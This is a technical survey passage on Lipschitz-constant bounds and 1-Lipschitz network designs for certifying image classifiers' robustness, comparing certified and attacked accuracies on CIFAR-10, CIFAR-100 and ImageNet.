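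Another experiment better shows how accurate the local bounds are. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units, the product bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the chosen input is 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the local bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient norm. The most accurate variant's bound fell most sharply at a radius of 1/25. Narrower ranges in the early layers reduce ℓ in the later layers, which narrows the ranges there too, so many units probably become unable to switch slopes at almost the same radius. Once no unit can switch, the network is linear throughout the ball and the bound can match the gradient norm.

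A bound that is nearly exact on a tiny ball may still be of little use, because it proves nothing about inputs outside it. If L(ε) is the local bound for a ball of radius ε and M is the margin, the certified radius is the smaller of

ε and M / (√2 · L(ε)).

Suppose M/√2 is 1. If L(0.5) = 5, the Lipschitz bound limits the certified radius to 1/5 = 0.2. If L(0.25) = 3, the bound would allow 1/3, but it holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is 0.25. If L(0.1) = 1.5, the ball is again the limit, and the certified radius is 0.1. The best ball radius is between 0.1 and 0.5, so it makes sense to try several and keep the largest certified radius.

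*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* does this for a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to keep its gradients small. With radii from 1/256 to 1/2, the mean certified radius was 6.14 times the mean from the product bound. This figure combines the gains from the matrix inequality and from the restriction to a region. It is based on local bounds computed at only 20 images.

Local bounds must also be recomputed for every image, while a global bound is computed once per network. The closed-form variant takes almost no time per image, but its bounds are looser. For large regions, the local bound gets close to the global one, and the paper recommends global methods there because they take less computation.

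### Converting between norms

Converting an l2 bound into an l∞ bound can also make it looser. The conversion multiplies the bound by √n for n inputs, or 28 for 784 pixels, and this factor is exact only when every pixel has equal influence. A network that computes ReLU(x₁) and ignores the other 783 pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both norms, but the conversion gives 28.

We can avoid most of this loss by putting the l∞ norm into the program from the start. LipSDP limits the squared output change by ρ‖Δx‖², with the same weight for every input. Wang and colleagues give each input its own multiplier τ_j. In an equivalent form, their program proves that

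(Δy)² ≤ τ₁(Δx₁)² + … + τ_n(Δx_n)².

If no input changes by more than 1, the output changes by at most √(τ₁ + … + τ_n), which is the l∞ bound. The conversion from l2 is the special case where every τ_j equals ρ. For ReLU(x₁), the program can set τ₁ to 1 and the rest to zero, which gives the exact constant of 1.

On the digit networks, converting the l2 bound gives a moderately looser result than the direct l∞ program, assuming that the l2 and l∞ results are for the same trained networks. With 8 hidden units, the converted bound is 183 and the direct bound is 142, while the formal constant is 135. With 256 units, the two bounds are 521 and 425. A converted bound can still be tighter than a direct one when the direct method is crude. For the larger network, converting the l2 product bound gives about 1,000, much tighter than the 2,697 from multiplying the layers' l∞ norms.

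Going from the whole vector of scores to a margin causes a similar loss. The formula M/(√2 · L) assumes that a perturbation can lower the predicted class's score and raise its rival's as efficiently as possible. This is true if a network's two scores are x and −x. If they are x and 0, only the first can change, so their difference has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the formula uses √2 and gives a radius about 1.41 times too small. Bounding each difference F_c − F_j directly, as the formally verified certifier does, avoids this loss. For ten classes, this takes 45 programs instead of one. Because each difference is a single output, the √(π/2) guarantee applies to it directly in a network with one hidden layer.

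## Building networks that meet a chosen bound

Even the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinarily trained network can give certified radii too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate for that image can exceed that distance, however it is computed. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, changes each by about a third of one brightness level.

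The only remedy is to use a different network. For the same image, a classifier built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, although its margin is far smaller than 10.2.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen bound. The cross-entropy loss falls as margins grow, and the easiest way to increase every margin is to make the weights larger, which raises the Lipschitz constant by the same factor. If designers fix a bound on the constant before training, a larger margin at an image proves a larger minimum distance to the decision boundary. Most designers choose a bound of 1 and call the network 1-Lipschitz. This choice is a convention, since rescaling the scores leaves the certified radii unchanged.

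### Penalising the bound during training

One approach is to add a penalty to the training loss. In 2017 Cisse and co-authors proposed Parseval networks, which penalise each weight matrix W by

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

The penalty is zero when WᵀW = I. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values are 1. With β and the learning rate both set to ½, a gradient step on the penalty alone changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, three steps give 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98.

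During training, the classification loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. If each of 20 layers has a norm of 1.05, the product bound is 2.65 instead of 1. A penalty alone therefore gives no guarantee, and someone still has to compute a valid bound for the trained network.

Pauli and colleagues used LipSDP itself in training. The LipSDP inequality is linear in the multipliers when the weights are fixed, but training has to change the weights, which appear in products such as TW₁ and W₂ᵀW₂. They therefore fix T and add a row of blocks that removes the square. For one hidden layer and slopes between 0 and 1, the condition becomes

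```
|  −ρI     W₁ᵀT    0    |
|  TW₁     −2T     W₂ᵀ  |   ≼  0
|  0       W₂      −I   |
```

This is linear in W₁, W₂ and ρ. Eliminating the last row and column gives back the original matrix, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Training then keeps two copies of the weights, W and W̄, and repeats three steps:

1. Change W by gradient descent to reduce the classification loss, with a penalty for moving away from W̄.
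2. Solve an SDP for W̄ and ρ that keeps W̄ close to W and ρ small, subject to the matrix inequality.
3. Adjust a set of prices on the remaining differences between the copies, so that they gradually come to agree.

In a second version, the user chooses ρ in advance and the SDP only needs to find a W̄ that satisfies the inequality. The bound then holds throughout training, but only for W̄, so a user who wants the guarantee must deploy W̄. It may classify less accurately than W if the two copies still differ.

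Fixing T makes the method more conservative, because a poor choice can exclude networks that meet the bound, as T = ½I did for the ramp network. Pauli and colleagues suggest training an ordinary network first and taking T from its LipSDP solution.

For a network with 50 hidden units, trained on digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the penalty version lowered the certified bound from 96.6 to 8.74 with almost no loss of accuracy. Penalising large weights instead, to reach a similar bound, lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. But training with the penalty version took 43 minutes instead of one, and the semidefinite program (SDP) grows quickly with the size of the network.

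*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* avoids fixing T. Its Lip-Loop method splits each activation function into a straight line and a remainder with slopes between −1 and 1. For the ReLU this is

ReLU(v) = ½v + ½|v|.

After a change of variables, the matrix inequality is jointly linear in the transformed weights and the inverse multipliers. On digit recognition, Lip-Loop reached a bound of 9.8, compared with 13.2 for the method with fixed T. The equation linking the transformed weights to the original ones is still not convex, so the procedure may fail to converge. It also stops once the two sides of that equation agree within a tolerance, so the final weights need a separate LipSDP check.

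For large networks, the paper replaces this condition with a separate one for each layer. These separate conditions give only the product bound, so the paper's claim that the result equals the LipSDP bound is wrong in general.

### A layer from the matrix inequality

Another approach is to build each layer so that it meets the bound for any parameter values. The layer stores a matrix of free parameters and computes its weights from them with a fixed formula, so gradient descent can change the parameters without constraint. The simplest example is spectral normalisation, which uses V/‖V‖ as the weights, where V is the matrix of free parameters and ‖V‖ is its largest singular value.

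Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive many such layers from a single condition. Take a residual layer

h(x) = x + Gφ(Wᵀx + b),

where the slopes of φ lie between 0 and 1, and look for a G that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the LipSDP argument requires

‖Δx + GΔz‖² − ‖Δx‖² + 2Δzᵀ Λ (WᵀΔx − Δz) ≤ 0

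for all vectors Δx and Δz. Expanding the first square cancels ‖Δx‖² and leaves

2Δxᵀ(G + WΛ)Δz + Δzᵀ(GᵀG − 2Λ)Δz ≤ 0.

Only the first term contains Δx. If G + WΛ were not zero, we could choose a Δz for which this term is nonzero and then make it as large as we like by scaling Δx. The inequality therefore forces G = −WΛ. What remains is ΛWᵀWΛ ≼ 2Λ. Setting Λ = 2T⁻¹, where T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, turns this into WᵀW ≼ T, and the layer becomes

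h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ φ(Wᵀx + b).

This layer is 1-Lipschitz whenever WᵀW ≼ T. In one dimension, with W = T = 1, b = 0 and a ReLU, it computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. With T = 2 it computes x − ReLU(x), which is flat for positive inputs. Increasing T preserves the bound but weakens the nonlinear part of the layer.

Finding the best T would take an SDP for every layer at every training step. A formula is enough, because T only has to satisfy the inequality. Araujo and colleagues set each diagonal entry to a row sum of absolute values,

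t_i = Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij|.

To see why this works, write a_ij for the entries of WᵀW. For any vector u, |u_i u_j| ≤ ½(u_i² + u_j²), so

uᵀWᵀWu ≤ Σ_i Σ_j |a_ij| · ½(u_i² + u_j²) = Σ_i t_i u_i² = uᵀTu.

The formula can be more generous by giving each hidden unit i a positive number q_i, which training learns along with the weights:

t_i = Σ_j |(WᵀW)_ij| · q_j/q_i.

Every choice of q gives a valid layer. If W has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), equal values of q give T the diagonal entries 2 and 3. Making q₁ twice as large as q₂ changes these entries to 1.5 and 4, which lets the first unit have more effect and the second less. The first published code broke the guarantee by adding a tiny constant to the denominator q_i, and an erratum later corrected the error.

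These row sums ignore the signs of the entries, so they can be larger than necessary. For the three unit vectors at 120 degrees from the previous section, every row sum is 2, but T = ‖W‖²I = 1.5 · I is enough. Setting T = ‖W‖²I gives an earlier design, the convex potential layer. However, using the same value for every unit can make some entries of T larger than necessary. If W is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, the convex potential layer sets both diagonal entries of T to 100, and the second unit has almost no effect on the layer's output. The row sums give 100 and 1.

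The same condition covers layers without a skip connection. If WᵀW ≼ T, then W T^(−1/2) has norm at most 1, because

‖W T^(−1/2)Δx‖² = Δxᵀ T^(−1/2) WᵀW T^(−1/2) Δx ≤ ‖Δx‖².

Setting T = ‖W‖²I gives spectral normalisation, and using the row sums for T gives the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL). These linear layers work with any 1-Lipschitz activation function, including GroupSort. The residual layer is more restricted because its proof requires an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1.

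### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, solve the matrix inequality without the skip connection. Their sandwich layer puts the activation function between two matrices:

h(x) = √2 Aᵀ Ψ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹ B x + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries can take any positive values during training. A formula called the Cayley transform computes suitable matrices A and B from unconstrained parameters.

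To prove that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, take Ψ² as the matrix of multipliers and write w = ΨΔz. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared output change is 2‖w‖² − 2‖Bᵀw‖². Subtracting ‖Δx‖² and adding the constraint term 2√2 wᵀBΔx − 2‖w‖² gives

−‖Δx − √2 Bᵀw‖²,

which is never positive.

When we stack these layers, there is no nonlinearity between the Aᵀ of one layer and the B of the next, so the two multiply into a single weight matrix. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network whose neighbouring weight matrices share parameters. Wang and Manchester prove that this construction can produce every feed-forward network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality for the chosen bound, and no others. A designer therefore gets the accuracy of LipSDP without solving an SDP.

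Individual weight matrices may have norms above 1 even when the bound for the whole network is 1, as in the ramp network. A method that limits every layer's norm to 1 rules out these weights.

### Orthogonal layers

Spectral normalisation sets a weight matrix's largest singular value to 1 but can leave the others much smaller. If ten layers each have a singular value of 0.5 and the corresponding directions align from layer to layer, an input change in that direction shrinks by a factor of about 1,000. Gradients shrink in the same way, which makes deep networks of this kind hard to train. Orthogonal weights avoid this because they preserve length in every direction.

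There are several formulas for computing an orthogonal matrix from a free matrix θ. These are the main ones that Brau and colleagues list:

| Method | Weight matrix | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | exp(A), with A = θ − θᵀ | A series of matrix powers |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ | One matrix inverse |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | An inverse square root |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | An inverse, small if θ is narrow |

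The formulas don't all produce the same matrices. In two dimensions, A has one free number, a. The exponential rotates the plane by the angle a, while the Cayley transform rotates it by 2 arctan(a) in the opposite direction. The Cayley angle can approach 180 degrees but never reach it. More generally, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform can't produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, including any reflection.

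BRO, the block reflector, consists entirely of reflections. The matrix P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of θ. Subtracting twice this projection reverses the part of the vector inside that space and leaves the rest alone. The result is orthogonal because it is symmetric and

(I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

This is useful only if θ has fewer columns than rows. If θ is square and invertible, P is the identity and the formula returns −I regardless of training. With 16 columns and 512 rows, the matrix to invert is only 16 by 16. A single reflector can't represent most rotations, but a product of reflections can represent any orthogonal matrix.

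*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses orthogonal layers in a network called BRONet and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods at a small radius.

Convolutions need an extra step, because making the small set of shared weights orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform turns the convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. The transform preserves l2 length, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each matrix has norm at most 1. Cayley, LOT and BRO apply their formulas at each frequency. The earlier convolution y(i) = u(i) + u(i−1) multiplies the lowest frequency by 2 and the highest by 0, so it is far from orthogonal.

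However, the resulting filter usually covers the whole image, so programs have to multiply in the frequency domain and transform back, in every layer and for every input. SOC avoids the Fourier transform but has to compute several convolutions per layer instead, even after training.

### Optimising on the set of orthogonal matrices

All these formulas add computation to every forward and backward pass in training. The alternative is to start with orthogonal weight matrices and change the optimiser to keep them orthogonal.

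Ordinary gradient steps would gradually break this property. For example, suppose a point on a circle always moves at right angles to its radius, by 1% of its current distance from the centre. Each step multiplies that distance by √1.0001, so after 1,000 steps the point is 5% too far out.

Brau and colleagues describe the correction in two steps. With G for the ordinary gradient at an orthogonal matrix W, first remove the part that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices:

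g = G − ½W(WᵀG + GᵀW).

Then move along the curved set instead of in a straight line:

W_new = W exp(−α Wᵀg),

where α is the learning rate. The matrix Wᵀg changes sign when transposed, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product. On the circle, this amounts to changing the point's angle instead of adding a straight step.

No one has found such an update for convolution filters, according to Brau and colleagues. LipNeXt, a 2026 design by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson for networks with a billion parameters, avoids the problem by not learning any filters. Each of its layers computes

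x ↦ Rᵀ S(Rx).

The orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at each position of the image, S moves values to neighbouring positions, and Rᵀ mixes the channels again. S has no parameters and only rearranges values, so, with R orthogonal, the layer preserves length exactly. S must move some channels differently from others, because otherwise R and Rᵀ would cancel. Many layers together can combine information from distant parts of the image, as a stack of small convolutions does.

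LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in these updates to save computation, so its matrices are orthogonal only up to rounding errors. A strict certificate has to allow for these errors.

### Valid by design but not always tight

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound for the whole network is also 1. The calculation that gave 790,000 for AlexNet then gives a useful bound without a solver. The network's true constant may still be less than 1. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has a constant of 1, but together they multiply both inputs by 0.1, so their combined constant is 0.1.

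Wang and Manchester measured this effect on small networks trained to imitate a function that jumps between 0 and 1. Since the jumps are infinitely steep, a network should use all the slope it may have. The table gives the steepest slope that a search found as a percentage of the certified bound:

| Layer type | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 77.2% | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Orthogonal | 74.1% | 72.8% | 64.5% |
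| Residual, with T from row sums | 99.9% | 90.5% | 67.9% |
| Sandwich | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.0% |

For a bound of 1, every layer of the orthogonal network came within 1% of its own limit, but the steepest slope found for the whole network was only 74.1% of the bound. The steepest slope found for the sandwich network was close to the bound, although the product of its layer norms was 65.9. A search can miss the steepest point, so the true percentages may be higher. These are tiny curve-fitting networks, and the differences may be smaller in image classifiers.

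Even if a network's slope is as steep as the bound allows everywhere, its certified radii can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class score decreases from 1.5 to 0.5 between x = −1 and x = 0, rises back to 1.5 at x = 1, and then falls to zero at x = 2.5. Its slope is always 1 or −1. At x = 0 the certified radius is 0.5, but the boundary is 2.5 away. The certificate is exact only if the score equals the distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues call networks designed to meet this condition "signed distance classifiers".

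### Training for large margins

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins is certifiable but useless, so the training loss has to reward margins directly. A prediction has a certified radius above ε when its margin exceeds √2Lε. The hinge loss penalises any shortfall:

max(0, √2Lε − M).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the loss is zero once the margin reaches 0.71. A smoother alternative is to subtract an offset m from the correct class's score, divide all the scores by a number t called the temperature, and apply the usual cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a final multiplication by t, this gives

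t · log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge loss with m in place of √2Lε. Araujo and colleagues found that a larger offset lowers ordinary accuracy but raises certified accuracy at large radii.

GloRo, the method behind the "globally robust" networks whose certifier Tobler and colleagues tested, turns certification into classification. It adds one more class to the network, with the score

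F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of F_j(x) + √2Lε,

where c is the predicted class among the original ones. The extra class wins exactly when the margin is too small to certify radius ε. For example, let the scores be 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, with L = 1. At ε = 0.5 the extra class scores 1.1 + 0.71 = 1.81, which is less than 2.0, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.7 it scores 2.09 and wins, which means that the network abstains.

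Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one, which is never the correct answer. GloRo recomputes the Lipschitz bound L from the current weights instead of fixing it in advance, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the margin or by lowering L.

The distance between images from different classes limits the certified radii that any loss can achieve. If two such images are a distance of 1 apart and both are classified correctly, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 1. Large margins for some images can therefore mean smaller margins for others. A later method, EMMA, adjusts the offsets to each image's closest rival class, so that training doesn't focus on classes that are already far behind. BRONet's logit annealing loss gives less weight to images whose margin is already comfortably above the target, so that training concentrates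 on the others.

### What norm-limited networks can represent

A Lipschitz limit does not by itself restrict which predictions a classifier can make. Dividing the scores of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions and smaller margins. It is harder to determine whether a particular type of network can represent the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest margins.

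Plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have norm at most 1 can't even compute the absolute value |x| between −1 and 1. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so on either side of zero the output must change as much as the input. No layer can enlarge a change, so no layer may shrink one either. A ReLU that is switched off while its input changes would remove part of the change, so every first-layer unit with a changing input must stay active over the whole interval. The layer's output is then a straight-line function of x. The same argument applies to each later layer, so a network that preserves these changes can compute only a straight-line function, not |x|.

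The usual formula |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) uses two weight matrices, each with norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives ½|x|, which halves every margin and every certified radius.

The restriction comes from limiting each layer separately, not from the ReLU alone. For the unscaled two-unit network, the LipSDP inequality holds with ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, because the quadratic form is −(Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)². The sandwich construction therefore includes this network with a bound of 1.

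Another approach is to change the activation function, as Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse did in 2019 with GroupSort, which sorts its inputs in groups. For example, a network with GroupSort can compute |x| using two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort turns this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 returns |x|.

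They also proved that GroupSort networks with limited norms can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded region. The proof needs two properties: the maximum and minimum of any two such networks are also such networks, and for any two inputs, some such network matches the target function at both.

For a fixed point x and any other point y, some network matches f at both. That network stays above f − ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the maximum of the corresponding networks is above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x. Repeating this for enough points x and taking the minimum of the results gives a network within ε of f everywhere. The networks can compute these maxima and minima by sorting.

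Brau and colleagues point out that this theorem limits the weights in the l∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the l2 norm, which most certificates use.

Residual connections are another solution. The residual layer derived above computes −|x| with an ordinary ReLU. In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region.

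Both theorems cover only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for several outputs. One output is enough for a two-class decision, but a classifier with ten classes needs ten scores. If a separate 1-Lipschitz network approximates each score, the combined network's Lipschitz constant may be as large as √10. The difference between two scores then has a constant of at most 2, compared with √2 when the vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz, so the guaranteed radius falls from M/√2 to M/2. The theorems also prove only that a suitable network exists. It may be very large, and gradient descent may not find it.

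## Certified accuracy compared with accuracy under attack

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius that is much too small. The earlier ramp classifier, with score f(x) − 0.5, has a certified radius of 0.5 at both x = 1 and x = 5. Its decision boundary is at x = 0.5, so the true distance is 0.5 from the first input and 4.5 from the second. To measure how much this conservatism affects predictions, we have to compare distances at individual inputs or accuracies over a whole test set.

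### Three accuracies for one network

Fix a network, a norm and a radius ε. Brau and colleagues define the robust accuracy as the probability that the network classifies an input correctly and no perturbation within ε changes the prediction. Nobody can compute this for a large network, but the limits on each input's distance carry over to the test set:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

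The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack reflects both loose certificates and weak attacks. Suppose the ramp's test set consists of the inputs 0.9, 2, 3 and 5, all with the correct label "high", and the radius is 3. The distances to the boundary are 0.4, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so the robust accuracy is 25%. No certified radius exceeds 0.5, so the certified accuracy is 0%. The gradient is zero at every input except 0.9, so PGD without random starts succeeds only there, and the attacked accuracy is 75%. The loose certificate accounts for 25 points of the gap and the weak attack for 50. For a real network, we would see only the total gap of 75 points.

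### Results for Lipschitz networks

Few papers report certified and attacked accuracy for the same network. *LipShiFT* (2025) notes that very few report AutoAttack results on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* does so for BRONet-M, its medium-sized network. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, do so for CHORD LiResNet, a residual network with large orthogonal layers near its end. All figures below are percentages, the radii are in the l2 norm, and the attack is AutoAttack:

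| Network and data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10, certified | 81.1 | 69.9 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-10, attacked | 81.1 | 76.1 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| CHORD LiResNet, CIFAR-10 with generated images, certified | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| CHORD LiResNet, CIFAR-10 with generated images, attacked | 87.0 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| BRONet-M, CIFAR-100, certified | 54.3 | 40.0 | 28.7 | 19.4 |
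| BRONet-M, CIFAR-100, attacked | 54.3 | 47.3 | 41.0 | 35.5 |
| BRONet-M, Tiny-ImageNet, certified | 41.0 | 29.2 | 19.7 | 12.3 |
| BRONet-M, Tiny-ImageNet, attacked | 41.0 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 27.5 |

The gap widens with the radius, from 6.2 points to 22.2 for BRONet-M on CIFAR-10. Araujo and colleagues found the same pattern in their residual networks, with gaps of up to 4.5, 9.6 and 14.1 points at these radii and 21.7 at a radius of 1. A likely reason is that the certificate assumes the margin falls as steeply as possible all the way to the boundary, which is less realistic over longer distances. AutoAttack may also miss more adversarial examples at larger radii, and these figures don't show how much each effect contributes.

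We can also compare radii at equal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BRONet-M's attacked accuracy at 72/255 is 69.7%, almost the same as its certified accuracy at 36/255. On CIFAR-100, its attacked accuracy at 72/255 is 41.0% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is 40.0%. Across the test set, the certified radii are therefore too small by a factor of at most about two, though the factor can be much larger for individual images, as it was for the ramp at x = 5.

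The limits are sometimes enough to rank two networks. At radius 36/255, CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy of 78.1% exceeds BRONet-M's attacked accuracy of 76.1%. If both papers used the same test images, CHORD LiResNet is the more robust network at that radius, and no better attack or certificate could reverse the order. At 72/255 the ranges between certified and attacked accuracy overlap, so the limits don't determine which network is more robust.

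Certified accuracy alone can give a misleading ranking. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced convex potential layers, reports that networks with these layers have slightly lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 than networks with SOC layers, but about 10 points higher accuracy under attack at an l2 radius of 0.6. The paper suggests that the convex potential networks' effective Lipschitz constant is lower than the theoretical one. The attack was PGD with only ten steps, so some of the lead may be due to a weak attack.

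The BRONet paper cites accuracy under attack always being higher than certified accuracy as a sign that its certificates are correct. This is a weak check because an attack could succeed on hundreds of certified images without bringing accuracy under attack below certified accuracy. A better test is to look for successful attacks on the certified images.

The highest deterministic certified accuracies in these comparisons are those of LipNeXt, the shift-based design with up to two billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do not report accuracy under attack. These are certified accuracies in the l2 norm for LipNeXt and the larger BRONets:

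| Network | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| BRONet, ImageNet | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
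| BRONet, ImageNet | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, ImageNet | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | not reported | not reported |

On ImageNet, the *LipNeXt* paper claims a lead of 3 points at a radius of 36/255. The lead is only half a point over BRONet with generated images, although LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters. The lead is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, against 14.2% for an earlier network. Without attack results for the ImageNet networks, LipNeXt's robust accuracy at 36/255 could be anywhere from its certified accuracy of 41.2% to its clean accuracy of 57.0%.

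*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also claims state-of-the-art certified accuracy for a network with internal randomness and a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Certifying a prediction requires sampling, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from deterministic certificates.

Certified accuracies can also change after publication. For the largest residual network of Araujo and colleagues, Hu and colleagues (2023) list 51.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, while the 2026 *LipNeXt* paper lists 47.1%. The correction to the layer's published code may explain the difference.

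### Results in the l∞ norm

These figures are of little use for judging robustness to l∞ perturbations. A change of 2/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of 2/255 · √3072 ≈ 0.43, slightly more than 108/255. BRONet has 68.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l∞ radius of 2/255, but its l2 certificates give a certified accuracy below 42.5% at that radius.

Other methods train networks for l∞ certification with interval bounds, which track the range of every unit, or with tighter variants. The BRONet paper collects these CIFAR-10 results from earlier work:

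| Method | l∞ radius | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 62.6 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| TAPS | 8/255 | 49.1 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

At 8/255 the certified and attacked accuracies differ by less than half a point, so we know these networks' robust accuracy almost exactly, but it is low. Training has made the networks easy to certify and greatly reduced their accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

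Adversarial training gives much higher accuracy under attack. Brau and colleagues put the current record on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That record is for l∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the same as in the last three rows, where accuracy under attack is about 35%. The record-holding network has no certificate, so a better attack could lower its 74%, but the attack would have to remove more than half of that accuracy to bring the network down to the level of the certified ones.

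### Checking one input at a time

At a radius of 108/255, BRONet-M's certificates and AutoAttack together leave 22.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images undecided. Pointwise methods can settle some such cases by analysing the network only within the chosen radius of one input.

Complete verification either proves that a prediction is stable or returns an adversarial example. For the ramp at x = 5 with ε = 4.4, the inputs run from 0.6 to 9.4. The first ReLU is active throughout, and the second switches on at x = 1, so the verifier checks the inputs below and above x = 1 separately. Below x = 1 the score is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.1, and above it the score is 0.5, so the prediction is stable. With ε = 4.6, the lower part extends to x = 0.4, where the score is −0.1, and the verifier returns that point. Repeating the test with other radii narrows down the true distance of 4.5.

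A network with n switching units can have 2ⁿ parts. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and co-authors that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and they say this rules out using it in real time on networks of practical size.

Bound propagation avoids the split by passing guaranteed bounds through the layers. The simplest version uses intervals. On the ramp at x = 5, the first ReLU returns at least 5 − ε and the second at most 4 + ε, so their difference is at least 1 − 2ε. This bound stays above 0.5 only for ε below 0.25, half the radius certified by the Lipschitz constant. The bound is loose because intervals don't track that both units depend on the same x.

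Linear bound propagation keeps that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For ε = 4.4, the second ReLU's input v runs from −0.4 to 8.4, and its output lies on or below the line through the two ends:

ReLU(v) ≤ (8.4/8.8)(v + 0.4).

Subtracting this line from the first unit's output, x, gives a lower bound on f with a minimum of 0.6 at x = 0.6. The score is therefore at least 0.1, and no split is necessary. The same calculation works for every ε below 4.5.

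Linear bounds become loose when several units can switch and the errors of their lines add up. Consider the score

s(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

at the input (−1, 0), with an l∞ radius of 1. The score there is 1.2 and the l∞ Lipschitz constant is 2, so the global bound certifies only 0.6. Within the radius, each ReLU's input v lies between −3 and 1, so its output is at most (v + 3)/4. The two outputs then add up to at most (2x₁ + 6)/4, which can reach 1.5, and the score might be as low as −0.3. In fact the two outputs never add up to more than 1, so the score stays at 0.2 or higher.

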